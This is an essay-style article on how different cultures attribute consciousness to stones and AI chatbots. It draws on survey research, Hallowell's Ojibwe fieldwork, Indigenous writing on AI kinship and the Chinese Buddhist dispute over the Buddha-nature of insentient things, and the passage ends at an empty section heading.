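# Cultural differences in attributing consciousness to machines and stones

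## Attributing consciousness, conceiving of it and its being possible

People in different societies seem to differ in what they take to be conscious. Someone who grew up in one society may say that a certain stone, or a chatbot such as ChatGPT, might be conscious, while someone who grew up in another may say that the idea makes no more sense than a jealous triangle. Anthropologists have long discussed a case involving stones among the Ojibwe of North America, and researchers now ask people in several countries similar questions about chatbots. Some writers conclude that members of certain societies find conscious stones or machines easier to conceive of than other people do.

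The two speakers may not be disagreeing about the same thing, though. One says that a stone might be conscious, which is a claim about what is possible. The other says that the idea makes no sense, which denies that anyone can coherently suppose it. Neither has said that the stone is conscious. How much they disagree depends on what each means by "conscious" and which question each is answering.

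### Consciousness, life, intelligence, soul and personhood

Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) defines consciousness through examples of experiences: the look of a page, the sting of a pinch on the back of the hand, a silently hummed tune, the feeling of thirst. The knowledge that pomegranates are red, which a person has even while thinking of something else, is mental but is not an experience. To be conscious is to have experiences or, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, for there to be "something it is like" to be that thing. Philosophers often call this "phenomenal consciousness" to distinguish it from being awake or having self-knowledge. A stone is therefore conscious only if it has some experience, however dim or simple.

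Being alive is different from being conscious, as the philosopher Susan Schneider and three co-authors argue in a white paper excerpted in Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025). They use NASA's definition of life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. By that definition, a microbe is alive but may have no experiences, and an AI system could in principle have experiences without being alive.

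Intelligence and consciousness are similarly distinct. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth associates intelligence with doing and consciousness with being. Intelligence is the ability to reach complex goals by flexible means, and a system could have a great deal of it without there being anything it is like to be that system. Schneider and her co-authors allow that a very simple artificial system might have sensations like a worm's but little intelligence. Seth suspects that only living things can be conscious. That is a hypothesis about what consciousness requires, which it could not be if "alive" and "conscious" meant the same thing.

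In religious traditions that include souls, a soul is usually something a being has or lacks, and it often outlasts the body. A believer can hold that a man in a coma still has his soul even though he no longer experiences anything, and a materialist can hold that a dog feels pain while denying that anything has a soul.

Personhood may also be a matter of social position. In *Mind*, the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann (2021) recounts Marcel Mauss's 1938 argument about the Zuni, a Pueblo people of North America. Mauss thought that a Zuni person was first of all the holder of a role in the clan, with a name and title that would later pass to someone else. He accepted that the Zuni had inner lives but thought they did not define a person by them. If personhood is a role, a community could in principle give it to something that feels nothing. So people who address a stone as a person may or may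 not think it has experiences.

### Three questions about a stone or a machine

Whether people attribute consciousness to a machine or a stone is a separate question from whether they can conceive of its being conscious, and both are separate from whether it could be conscious. Almost any combination of yes and no answers is possible.

To attribute consciousness to something is to say or believe that it is conscious, or to act as if it is. These three do not always go together. Theriault and Young (2014) observe that people think of a clock or a car as having "a mind of its own" even while they understand that real mental states might require a brain. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, the philosopher Uwe Peters (2026) reserves the word "attribution" for the outward expression and lists ten attitudes that could lie behind the sentence "ChatGPT is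 conscious". They include strategic pretence, a wish to give the expected answer, imaginative play, belief and delusion. His example of pretence is the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, which markets its product as an "empathetic friend" but states on a help page that Replika is not sentient. A user engaged in imaginative play may also believe that the chatbot feels nothing. Feelings can conflict with beliefs too. Seth compares the impression that a chatbot is conscious to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

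It is conceivable that a thing is conscious if one can coherently suppose or imagine that it is, whether or not anyone believes it. Schneider, for example, can conceive of a conscious chatbot, though she thinks that existing ones such as ChatGPT and Gemini are not conscious. In *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, she argues that they produce sentences about their own feelings because developers trained them on a vast body of human writing about feelings. But she also considers a language model running on a sentient system, which would combine fluent speech with some degree of feeling, and she discusses how humans should treat a conscious machine more intelligent than they are.

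Many members of the public seem to be in a similar position. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked American adults in May 2024 how likely it was that AI systems had subjective experience, which they explained as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view. The median answer was 5% for the time of the survey and 60% for 2100. Among AI researchers, the medians were 1% and 70%. Someone who gives conscious AI a 60% chance by 2100 can hardly think the idea makes no sense, whatever she thinks of today's systems.

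On this definition, conceivability is a property of the idea and does not vary from person to person. People can still differ in whether they manage to conceive of the thing, and in how easily they do so. If an Ojibwe elder can coherently suppose that a stone has experiences and an accountant in Chicago cannot, the idea is conceivable and the accountant has trouble conceiving of it. If the supposition contains a hidden contradiction, the idea is not conceivable, even if it seemed natural to the elder. The claim that some societies find conscious stones "more conceivable" is therefore about people and needs evidence about them.

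Whether a stone or a machine could be conscious is a separate question from whether people attribute consciousness to it or can conceive of it as conscious. If consciousness requires living cells, a society that attributes it to chatbots is wrong, even if every member agrees. Something could also be capable of consciousness without anyone ever having suspected it. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether being able to conceive of something is evidence that it is possible, which would be a pointless argument if the two were the same.

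### Natural and metaphysical possibility

"Could" is ambiguous. Something is naturally possible if it could happen given the actual laws of nature, and metaphysically possible if it could have been the case in the widest sense, whatever the laws of nature are. A spaceship that travels faster than light is naturally impossible according to current physics, but many philosophers would say that the universe could have had other laws, which might have allowed one. A married bachelor is impossible under any laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* describes a continuing debate over whether the laws of nature have a special kind of necessity. If the laws could not have been different, natural and metaphysical possibility coincide.

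The distinction matters for machines because most of the well-known doubts about them are limited in scope. Seth argues that running a computation is probably not enough for consciousness, drawing on facts about living brains. For instance, neurons keep themselves alive, and some appear to fire to clear away their own metabolic waste, which no silicon chip needs to do. He concludes that consciousness may well be out of reach for silicon-based digital computers, but adds that his argument doesn't rule out artificial consciousness altogether. This reads most naturally as a claim about what the actual laws of nature allow. Schwitzgebel notes that John Searle and Roger Penrose, two of the most prominent deniers of AI consciousness, also confined their doubts to standard computer architectures. He knows of no well-known argument that every future AI, broadly defined, must lack consciousness. Someone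 who says that a conscious machine makes no sense is therefore claiming much more than these sceptics do.

In everyday speech, people often use "might" to describe their evidence rather than either kind of possibility. A user who says that her chatbot might be conscious usually means that, for all she knows, it is. The percentages that Dreksler and colleagues collected also reflect respondents' evidence.

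### Animism, panpsychism and anthropomorphism

Three words recur in discussions of conscious stones and machines, and writers sometimes use them as if they were interchangeable.

Animism is the practice of treating some things that others call inanimate as alive, as persons or as having spirits. Writers differ on which of these they mean. None of the three is the same as having experiences, so we need further evidence to show that an animist attributes consciousness to such things.

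Panpsychism is the philosophical view that the basic constituents of matter have some form of consciousness. Nautilus' *A Clash of Perspectives on Panpsychism* explains the reasoning. A horse's experience is probably simpler than a human's, and a chicken's simpler than a horse's. Perhaps consciousness continues to fade through insects, plants and bacteria into inorganic matter without disappearing completely. A panpsychist may still hold that the particles in a stone have experiences but the stone as a whole has none, much as a crowd of conscious people need not be another conscious being. The general idea also has a long history in Europe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on panpsychism, Thales, one of the earliest Greek philosophers, reasoned that things with minds move themselves, that magnets move themselves, and that magnets therefore have minds.

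Anthropomorphism is attributing human characteristics, including mental ones, to something that is not human. Seth's definition adds that the similarities behind the attribution may be only superficial, so calling an attribution anthropomorphic comes close to calling it mistaken. The first, neutral definition is more useful when the question is whether the attribution is mistaken.

### How psychologists measure attribution

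Psychologists who study attribution mostly ask people to rate things. The most influential study of this type is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Its website presented thirteen characters, including a baby, a grown man and woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God and a robot named Kismet, but no stone. Visitors chose one of eighteen mental capacities, such as the capacity to feel pain, and compared all 78 pairs of characters on it. They rated each pair on a five-point scale with "Both equally" in the middle and "Much more this one" at each end. The analysis drew on 2,399 completed surveys, some of which were about personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more.

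The researchers averaged the ratings and looked at which capacities went together, for example whether characters that scored high on fear also scored high on hunger. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the differences between characters. The first, which the researchers named experience, is the capacity to feel, and it accounted for 88% of the variation. The second, which they named agency, is the capacity to plan and act, and it accounted for 8%. God scored high on agency and low on experience. The table shows how closely five of the eighteen capacities tracked each dimension (1 would be a perfect match).

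| Capacity | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 |
| Planning | .55 | .82 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 |

The ratings in the row for consciousness are hard to read directly as beliefs about consciousness. Gray and colleagues explained the item to respondents as being "capable of having experiences and being aware of things", and the ratings followed both dimensions almost equally. Respondents apparently took the word to involve thinking as well as feeling. Ratings of pain or fear are probably a better measure of consciousness, in the sense of having experiences, than ratings of "consciousness" are.

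Every answer in this format is a comparison, so someone who thinks that neither a frog nor a robot can feel embarrassed will mark "Both equally", as will someone who thinks that both can to the same degree. Other researchers avoid this problem by asking about one thing at a time, or by asking for a probability, as Dreksler and colleagues did.

All of these scales measure only the attributions that people are willing and able to report. Peters points out that research on chatbots has relied entirely on such self-reports, although a user may sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it. The scales were not built to measure conceivability. Schneider would presumably give ChatGPT the lowest rating for capacity to feel pain, and so would someone who finds the whole idea unintelligible. Questions about the future help a little. Dreksler and colleagues also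 asked how likely it was that AI would never have subjective experience, and the median answer was 25% among the public and 10% among AI researchers. But a respondent who answers 100% may think that conscious machines are inconceivable, that they are conceivable but the laws of nature forbid them, or merely that nobody will ever build one. Averaging people's ratings also doesn't measure whether such machines are possible.

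### Country as a stand-in for culture

When researchers report a cultural difference in such ratings, "culture" usually means country of residence. Country is easy to record, and it correlates with language, schooling and religious history. But it also correlates with wealth, the age of the population and how many people have used a chatbot, any of which could affect the ratings even if people in different countries had the same ideas about minds.

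People within one country also differ. The respondents to Gray and colleagues' survey were mostly white and Christian, yet Republicans rated the robot lower in agency than Democrats did, and more religious respondents rated the chimpanzee and the dog lower in agency and God higher. These contrasts need some caution, because the researchers found 23 significant differences in 234 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about twelve. They are still enough to show that a national average can hide differences between groups.

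Anthropologists study groups much smaller than countries, and their findings complicate the use of a translated questionnaire. Luhrmann cites Godfrey Lienhardt's report that the Dinka of southern Sudan had no notion closely matching the modern Western "mind", an inner place that stores a person's experiences. Ordinary talk can also hide a distinction that people do make. The Vezo of Madagascar speak as if upbringing made the whole child, body included. But when Rita Astuti asked Vezo adults about an imaginary adopted child, they expected her body to resemble her birth parents' and her opinions to resemble those of the couple who raised her. In a further study, Vezo adults credited a dead man with more capacity for thought and feeling than for hunger, and the gap widened when the researchers invited them to think about religion. One community can thus give different answers in different settings.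 Grouping people by country of residence hides this variation and can miss a community altogether. An ordinary national sample of Canada or the United States, for example, would include very few Ojibwe, who live on both sides of the border.

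## Ojibwe speech about living stones

The best-known evidence about what Ojibwe people think of stones comes from one short conversation. Between 1930 and 1940 the American anthropologist A. Irving Hallowell made seven summer visits to the Ojibwe of the Berens River, which flows into Lake Winnipeg in Manitoba. William Berens, a local chief, was his guide and translator. Hallowell once asked an old man, "Are all the stones we see about us here alive?" The man thought for a long while and replied, "No! But some are."

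Hallowell repeated the story in several publications, and most readers know it from his 1960 essay *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View*, which does not name the old man. Żerkowski (2020), in *A. Irving Hallowell's research on the Ojibwe animism*, identifies him as Alec Keeper, also known as Giiwiich, and cites another version in which his whole answer is "Some are".

The question was about life, and Keeper didn't say whether the living stones had experiences. We also can't be sure what he took "alive" to mean, because the essay gives the exchange only in English. The anthropologist Mary Black, who worked with Ojibwe speakers in Minnesota and Ontario in the 1960s and 1970s, studied their general term for living things. According to Żerkowski, she translated it both as "those who are living" and as "those who have power", meaning the power to change shape, appear in dreams or control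 events. If Keeper had a word like that in mind, he may have meant that some stones are powerful.

### What the grammar shows

Ojibwe nouns fall into two classes, which Europeans named "animate" and "inanimate", with different plural endings. The word for stones, *asiniig*, ends in the animate plural *-iig*, as Harvey (2017) notes in *If Not all Stones Are Alive…*. This led Hallowell to ask whether people who spoke of stones this way also thought stones were alive.

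A noun's place in the animate class may not mean that speakers think the thing it names is alive. The class includes all words for people and animals, but also the words for thunder, kettles, pipes and some kinds of tree. *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) reports that in Plains Cree, a related language, a record player is animate while a radio is inanimate. Cree speakers probably don't think that record players are alive but radios aren't. Hallowell compared the classes to grammatical gender, which can be just as arbitrary. A French speaker uses a feminine noun for a table without thinking that tables are female. Hallowell also reported that Ojibwe speakers were not consciously aware of the distinction and could not state it in the abstract.

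The linguist Joseph Greenberg had proposed a test for whether a grammatical class reflects more than grammar. It does if speakers behave in some common way towards everything in the class, so that an observer could predict from their behaviour which things belong to it. Hallowell thought one could make such predictions for some Ojibwe nouns, but he didn't claim this for all of them.

The caution was justified, because Keeper spoke a language in which all stones are grammatically animate, yet he answered that not all stones are alive. Hallowell concluded that the Ojibwe, like his own readers, don't perceive stones in general as living things. He suggested that the grammar goes with an Ojibwe habit of mind that "leaves a door open" to a stone showing signs of life in certain circumstances, which his readers would never expect. This is a plausible guess, but he did not test it. Kettles are also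 grammatically animate, but the essay contains no stories about kettles moving.

Hallowell also used the grammar to argue against another anthropologist, Diamond Jenness, who had written in 1935 that to the Ojibwe "all objects have life". Hallowell called this a gross overgeneralisation and said that, if it were true, the existence of an inanimate class would be puzzling. This argument is weak by his own standards, because if the animate class can include things that nobody thinks are alive, people may also think some things in the inanimate class are living. Keeper's "no" is much better evidence against Jenness, though it comes from only one man. Jenness had studied the Ojibwe of Parry Island in Ontario, far east of the Berens River, so both anthropologists may have been right about the people they talked to.

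### Stones that moved or answered

Keeper told Hallowell about a particular stone that moved during a ceremony of the Midewiwin, a society of healers and ritual specialists. Keeper's father, who led the ceremony, walked around the tent once or twice, returned to his place and began to sing. A big round stone then rolled around the tent along the path he had taken. Keeper said he had seen this happen several times and that others had seen it too.

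Hallowell collected several more such reports. Chief Berens owned a boulder whose contours suggested eyes and a mouth. His great-grandfather, Yellow Legs, had learned in a dream where to find it, on an island in Lake Winnipeg, and sent two men to fetch it. During ceremonies Yellow Legs would tap the boulder with a new knife, it would open its mouth, and he would take out a small leather sack of medicine. By the time Hallowell knew Berens, the boulder no longer did this. A man named Ketegas had an egg-shaped stone that he said was alive. "I can make it move," he told Hallowell, though he did not demonstrate it. He had twice lent it to sick people for the night and found it back in his pocket in the morning. Keeper gave Hallowell a smooth pebble and advised him to store it in a tin box, or it might "go".

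In another story, a white trader digging in his potato patch unearthed a large stone and sent for John Duck, the leader of a ceremony similar to the Midewiwin. The trader said the stone must belong to Duck's ceremonial pavilion. Duck did not seem pleased. He bent down, asked the stone in a low voice whether it had ever been in his pavilion, and reported that it had said no.

These stories differ in what they imply about consciousness. A stone can roll around a tent without feeling anything, and Hallowell says that the Ojibwe took the movement as a sign of the leader's power, not as the stone's decision. Ketegas, too, said that *he* could make his stone move. But a stone that correctly answers a question about its own past has to understand the question and remember where it has been. John Duck's stone is therefore the best candidate for consciousness in Hallowell's collection. Hallowell concluded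 only that Duck treated the stone as if it were a person. Duck may have believed that the stone heard him, but he may also have been following the etiquette of his office or politely telling the trader that he was wrong.

### Other-than-human persons

Hallowell's best-known idea is that the Ojibwe live among "other-than-human persons", beings that they treat as persons in social life. These beings include the sun, the Four Winds and the Thunderbirds, whose voices people hear as thunder. Such persons understand what people tell them and have a will of their own. After a clap of thunder, an old man asked his wife whether she had heard what was said. She replied that she hadn't caught it. A hunter named Birchstick shot at a bear and missed. He held it off with the butt of his gun and told it to go away if it wanted to live. The bear let go of the gun and left.

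Being a person in this sense depends on having an inner part, a soul, and has little to do with outward appearance. The soul stays the same when the outward form changes, as when a Thunderbird looks like a bird at one time and a woman at another. On Hallowell's account, sentience, will, memory and speech depend on the soul, so an other-than-human person is conscious. This distinguishes Hallowell's persons from the role-holders that Mauss described among the Zuni. If the Ojibwe regarded stones as persons in Hallowell's sense, they would be attributing experiences to them.

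Hallowell does not say that the Ojibwe considered stones in general to be conscious. In his account, some animate beings are not persons, and most stones are neither animate nor persons. The clearest exception is Flint, who in myth is the brother of the Four Winds and killed their mother by jumping out of her at birth. He later fought the Great Hare, who chipped pieces off him and told him that they might be useful to human beings some day. Flint speaks and fights, so the story presents him as conscious, but this does not show that anyone thought a piece of flint on the ground was conscious.

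The category of persons is also partly Hallowell's own construction. Black found that the Ojibwe have no word for it. Their term for living things sometimes refers to all living things and sometimes only to people, and her research did not support a separate class of persons that includes some non-humans. Hallowell's clearest statement that persons are self-aware is in a passage he wrote himself in the voice of an imaginary Ojibwe speaker. His anecdotes are better evidence of what people thought than his summary is.

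### Four readings of Keeper's answer

Keeper's answer was so short that scholars have fitted it into quite different theories of animism. The oldest is Edward Tylor's. As Swancutt (2019) explains in *Animism*, Tylor argued in 1871 that people first arrived at the idea of a soul by thinking about how living bodies differ from dead ones and about the human figures that appear in dreams, and then attributed souls to animals, plants and objects. He regarded this as a primitive stage of thought that science would replace. On his theory, Keeper meant that some stones contain a soul or spirit.

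The spirits in Tylor's examples warn people of danger and talk to them in their sleep, which suggests that the spirits have experiences. But a spirit that lives in a stone may be conscious even if the stone is not. Paul Radin, an anthropologist whom Hallowell quotes, wrote that if the Ojibwe and the Winnebago offered tobacco to an oddly shaped object, they did so because it belonged to a spirit or because a spirit was residing in it. On his account, the offering is meant for the spirit rather than the object.

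Having a soul may not mean having experiences. Vasili Shalugin, an elderly hunter from the Yukaghir people of Siberia, told the anthropologist Rane Willerslev that animals, trees and rivers are "people like us" because they move, grow and breathe. He said that stones, skis and food are alive too, but cannot move. Swancutt adds that some Yukaghir explain the difference by the number of souls. A stone has only one, called the shadow, whereas animals, trees and rivers have further souls that make them move, grow and breathe. Willerslev presents this as a distinction between conscious and unconscious beings. If he is right, these Yukaghir believe that a stone is alive and has a soul but is neither a person nor conscious. Researchers who used a questionnaire to ask them only whether stones have souls would get the wrong impression of what they think.

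Swancutt contrasts Siberian hunters with urban shamans in Stockholm, who hold that everything is alive and filled with "Spirit". The shamans attribute life more widely than the hunters do, or than Keeper did.

More recent writers have moved away from Tylor and treat animism as a way of relating to other beings. Nurit Bird-David, who studied the Nayaka of India, made an influential case for this in 1999. Harvey applies the approach to Keeper, whom he takes to have meant that all stones might be animate in theory but only some had active relationships with people. Harvey thinks we recognise persons by how they act towards others, such as whether they give and receive gifts properly. He cites Zuni prayer-sticks, which become persons through an exchange of gifts involving their maker, a turkey and an eagle. He also suggests that swearing at a computer is animistic.

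This reading does not imply that any stone is conscious. In a later passage that Żerkowski quotes, Harvey says that personhood consists in interactions between beings and is not an inner property such as having a mind. A stone could then be a person without feeling anything, and a stone with feelings would not be a person if nobody interacted with it. Harvey's account fits Chief Berens' boulder well, since the boulder was active when Yellow Legs used it in ceremonies and did nothing once the ceremonies had lapsed. But the account does not fit Keeper's words well. When Hallowell asked whether all the stones were alive, Keeper said no, rather than that they all might be or that the others were alive to somebody else. Żerkowski also points out that Hallowell explained personhood through the self and the soul, which Harvey wants to avoid.

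Philippe Descola distinguishes "interiority", which includes feelings, subjectivity and the ability to dream, from "physicality", which concerns the body and what it can do. He argues that animists think humans and many other beings have similar interiority but different bodies. In an Ojibwe myth that illustrates this, a man follows his Thunderbird wife to her country and finds that his in-laws hunt, talk and dance like people. But what they call beaver looks to him like frogs and snakes, and he can't enjoy eating it.

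A living stone would more clearly be conscious on this reading than on the other three, because it would have an interior much like ours. But it is hard to show that Keeper's stones belong with the Thunderbirds. Nobody told Hallowell that the stone in the tent was enjoying the song. Descola also counts "reactivity" as part of interiority, and a stone could react to things without feeling anything.

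The fourth and simplest reading is that Keeper was making an ordinary claim about certain stones, based on what they had done. He had seen one roll around a tent. A forager who is asked whether all the mushrooms in a wood are poisonous may give the same answer Keeper gave, and explaining it wouldn't require a theory of mushrooms. Hallowell came close to this view when he wrote that for the Ojibwe "the crucial test is experience". Black's fieldwork also supports it. The people she interviewed tended to speak only about what they had known through their own experience, and they expected other people's accounts to differ. Kenneth Morrison, a scholar of religion, likewise writes that the Ojibwe understand the purposes of other-than-human persons from their actual behaviour.

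But "experience" included dreams, as it would not for most scientists. A boy of about twelve said that he had found a Thunderbird lying on the rocks during a storm. His elders doubted him until a man who had dreamed of a Thunderbird confirmed his description. An Ojibwe claim about a stone could therefore depend on evidence, including dreams, and could turn out to be false.

The fourth reading fits Keeper's words best, and it requires us to consider each stone separately. His father's stone was alive because it moved, but movement doesn't show whether it had experiences. John Duck's stone understood speech, if Duck was sincere. Neither case supports the claim that the Ojibwe think stones in general are conscious.

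Hallowell's contrast was about what people expect of stones, and the stories don't show that Ojibwe people can conceive of something that others cannot. An American who follows the story of John Duck also imagines, at least for a moment, that a stone understood a question, even if she would never expect to meet such a stone.

### Lakota and Cree authors on stones and computers

Indigenous authors have also written about these questions. In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite ask whether people should treat AI systems as relatives. Three of them each draw on a different body of thought (Hawaiian, Cree or Lakota). They stress that there is no single Indigenous view and that none of them speaks for a community.

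Kite, who wrote the Lakota part, attributes much more to stones than Keeper did. She quotes her grandfather, Standing Cloud, who says of the stones in his hand that these ancestors will speak through him about what they see and know. She writes that stones see, know and want to help. She also quotes Descola's definition of interiority and says that in Lakota thought interiority extends to rocks, medicine bundles and weapons. Seeing and wanting could in principle occur without experience, as they might in a robot. But the definition includes feelings, so the natural reading is that she considers stones conscious, and she does not restrict this to some of them.

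For Kite, a relationship with an AI system is also a relationship with stones, because the materials in a computer come from mines. This does not mean that the system is conscious because its minerals are. Kite says she is not arguing about which things are intelligent enough to deserve a relationship. She also rejects the science-fiction scene in which an engineer brings a machine to life. In Lakota cosmology, spirits come from the stars and a powerful being named Tákuškaŋškaŋ gives them out, so humans cannot create them. She asks whether machines already contain spirits that came from elsewhere.

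Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, separates spirit from consciousness. He asks whether an AI system would automatically gain a spirit when it became self-aware, or whether systems that are not yet conscious already have spirits, as he thinks many objects do. If the second is possible, a thing can have a spirit without having experiences. The Ojibwe writer Drew Hayden Taylor seems to take the opposite view in his story *Mr. Gizmo*, which Lewis and colleagues quote in an epigraph. One character says that it has always been conscious, and so have the listener's bed and bike. The line is fiction, but it is the only Ojibwe statement here that uses the word "conscious", and it covers far more than some stones.

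At a dinner in early 2018, Pechawis also suggested to a group of mostly Native friends, from several nations, that they accept AI systems into their circle of kinship. Most of them were opposed, some vehemently. Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper whom he consulted separately, was more open. Goulet began by working out which kinship terms would apply, such as the word for a younger brother or sister. He said he would accept an AI system as kin, with the proviso that most people would treat a baby giraffe differently from a baby grandchild. One of the dinner guests later explained their caution in an email, writing that AI had already been promoted as an "exploitative, capitalist technology". This reason for refusing AI kinship would be just as good if AI turned out to be conscious.

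## The Buddhist dispute over whether insentient things have Buddha-nature

From the sixth century to the ninth, Chinese Buddhist monks argued in treatises and debates over whether walls, roof tiles, bamboo and stones have "Buddha-nature". Hallowell's evidence about Ojibwe stones, by contrast, consists of remarks and stories, and scholars have supplied most of the theory.

### Sentient beings and Buddha-nature

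In Buddhist usage, a sentient being is a being with a mind, such as a human, an animal or a god. *The doctrine of buddha-nature in Chinese Buddhism* explains Buddha-nature as the true nature of an awakened being, which exists within all living things even when worldly desires cover it. A being that has Buddha-nature can become a Buddha. According to *The Early Development of the Buddha-nature Doctrine in China* (Liu 1989), the idea became popular in China in the early fifth century, when a translation of the Nirvāṇa Sūtra appeared.

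In *Is Nirvana the Same as Insentience?*, Sharf (2014) describes why Indian Buddhists thought stones could not awaken. On the classical account, a living being is a continuing stream of physical and mental events. Its deliberate acts, or karma, shape what happens to it later, and only a sentient being can perform the acts that eventually lead to awakening. A stone does nothing deliberately, and it has no cravings or delusions to awaken from.

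However, a sentient being need not be having experiences at every moment. Some Indian texts describe gods who have bodies but stay unconscious for five hundred eons. In their previous lives they were meditators who mistook unconsciousness for liberation. As soon as a perception arises in one of these gods, the god falls from its heaven and is reborn elsewhere. Until then it has no more experience than a boulder. The texts still count it as a sentient being, presumably because it had a mind before and will have one again.

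The Nirvāṇa Sūtra says that all sentient beings have Buddha-nature and that "walls and fences, tiles and stones" do not. Any monk who argued that stones have Buddha-nature therefore had to account for a sentence that Buddhists attributed to the Buddha.

A monk who says that a stone has Buddha-nature could mean several things. He might think that the stone itself is aware. He might think that it does not exist apart from an aware mind, much as a stone in a dream does not exist apart from the dreamer. Or he might think that the line between sentient and insentient is a useful convention that disappears at the level of ultimate truth. He attributes experiences to the stone only if he holds the first view.

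### Two ways around the sūtra

Jingying Huiyuan (523–592) divided Buddha-nature in two. The "Buddha-nature that knows" is a mind capable of awakening, and only sentient beings have it. The "Buddha-nature that is known" is the reality that mind awakens to, and it is everywhere. Sharf, in *On the Buddha-nature of Insentient Things*, compares this to the modern distinction between knowledge and what exists. Huiyuan never said that stones have Buddha-nature, but his distinction allowed others to say so without claiming that stones know anything.

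Jizang (549–623) seems to have been the first to argue that insentient things, or at least plants, have Buddha-nature. He argued that there is ultimately no distinction between sentient and insentient, so either people, grass and trees all have Buddha-nature or none of them do. He wrote that when sentient beings attain Buddhahood, all grass and trees attain it at the same moment.

But Jizang, the first Chinese author known to have given plants Buddha-nature, immediately added that distinctions do hold from the ordinary standpoint. From that standpoint, grass and trees have no minds and so no delusions. It therefore makes little sense to speak of their awakening, just as someone who isn't dreaming can't wake from a dream.

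### Zhanran's argument in *The Diamond Scalpel*

Zhanran (711–782) wrote the best-known defence of the doctrine, *The Diamond Scalpel*, around 780. He was the ninth patriarch of the Tiantai school, which regarded the Lotus Sūtra as the Buddha's highest teaching. Pap (2019), in *Zhanran's Arguments in Support of His Buddha-Nature Theory*, considers it Zhanran's most creative work and notes that the title alludes to a simile in an older sūtra, which helped to connect a new theory with the words of the Buddha. Zhanran presents the argument as a dream he has after falling asleep while thinking about Tiantai doctrine. In the dream, he announces that insentient things have Buddha-nature and answers a questioner until he wakes up.

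According to Chen (2011), in *Chinese Tiantai Doctrine on Insentient Things' Buddha-Nature*, Zhanran starts from the claim that Buddha-nature pervades everything. An opponent could reply that "everything" here means every sentient being, so Zhanran uses two Tiantai teachings to include the land as well. The school divided existence into ten realms, from the hells up to the Buddhas, and taught that each realm includes the other nine. It also taught that a being's body and the land it lives in are identical. If every other realm includes the realm of the Buddhas, and a Buddha's body is identical with his land, then the bodies and lands of Buddhas are fused with those of all other beings. The lands, including their stones, must then have Buddha-nature too.

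Zhanran also held that there are no objects apart from mind. "Who then is sentient?" he asked. "What then is insentient?" If a stone does not exist apart from mind, we can't deny it Buddha-nature on the ground that it is mere matter.

Zhanran classed the sentence about walls and tiles as an expedient teaching, which the Buddha gave to correct a particular misunderstanding and did not intend as the final truth. Guanding, an earlier master of Zhanran's own school, had written that grass and trees have only the nature of grass and trees. Zhanran similarly claimed that Guanding had known better but had kept quiet because the time was not right. This is hard to believe, and a monk could use the same argument to claim that any predecessor agreed with him.

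The rest of the argument depends on its Tiantai premises, so someone who doubts that each realm includes the others need not accept that a stone has Buddha-nature. Even someone who accepts the premises could deny that the stone feels anything. The claim that no object exists apart from mind places the stone within a mind, whereas panpsychism places some form of consciousness within matter.

Specialists disagree about how much further Zhanran went. Chen argues that if the sentient and the insentient include each other, they can exchange the positions of observer and observed, so insentient things can take an active part in the path to Buddhahood. She points out that Zhanran attributed to them all three aspects of Buddha-nature, which in Tiantai include both wisdom and the reality known through it. In her dissertation, *The Liberation of Matter* (Chen, 2014), she concludes that he affirmed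 the Buddhahood of insentient beings. If a stone can be an observer, it is hard to see how it could have no experiences. But Chen infers this possibility from mutual inclusion, which is weaker evidence than a statement by Zhanran that stones observe us.

Tong (2017), in *Zhanran's Doctrine of "the Buddha-nature of Insentient Beings"*, emphasises Zhanran's criticism of the idea that Buddhahood has a substantial nature which only sentient beings can have. On this reading, Zhanran was correcting a mistake about Buddha-nature and need not have been claiming that stones have minds. Most scholars say that he contradicted the Nirvāṇa Sūtra, but a Macquarie University thesis on "Buddha-Nature" in Zhanran's *Adamantine Scalpel Treatise* explores how his claim could be a natural extension of the sūtra.

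### Bamboo shoots and dead donkeys

Some members of the Chan school (Zen in Japanese) defended the Buddha-nature of plants for almost the opposite reason. The *Treatise on Severing Discernment*, an eighth-century dialogue, accepts that grass and trees are insentient. It argues that because they have no mind, they have no thought of "me" or "mine", and so are already in accord with the Way. The student asks why killing a person is then a crime when cutting grass is not. The master replies that people falsely believe in a self, so killing a person involves an intention that has karmic consequences. Someone free of that belief would mind being cut no more than a tree in a forest does. This argument depends on plants lacking experiences.

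Other Chan masters thought the doctrine was absurd. Its supporters liked to quote a verse in which green bamboos are the "dharma-body", the ultimate reality that Buddhas embody, and chrysanthemums are wisdom. Shenhui (684–758) asked which sūtra predicts that a bamboo or chrysanthemum will attain awakening. He also cited the Nirvāṇa Sūtra, which defines an insentient thing as one that lacks Buddha-nature. Dazhu Huihai said that if bamboo were the dharma-body, people who ate bamboo shoots would be eating the dharma-body. He added that if insentient things were Buddhas, dead donkeys and dogs would be better off than living people, and his questioner could become a Buddha by dying on the spot.

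The donkey objection works well against the *Treatise on Severing Discernment*, because a corpse is as free of selfish thoughts as a tree is. It has less force against Zhanran, who did not base the Buddha-nature of stones on their lack of minds. It would be irrelevant if the supporters had meant that stones and corpses feel things, but Huihai evidently didn't think they meant that.

He also held that the dharma-body has no form of its own but takes form in response to things, as the moon appears in water. It may therefore appear as bamboo without the bamboo possessing it. Huangbo Xiyun (died around 850) taught that mind itself is Buddha and that everything containing spirit has Buddha-nature, which seems to exclude stones.

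### Walls that preach

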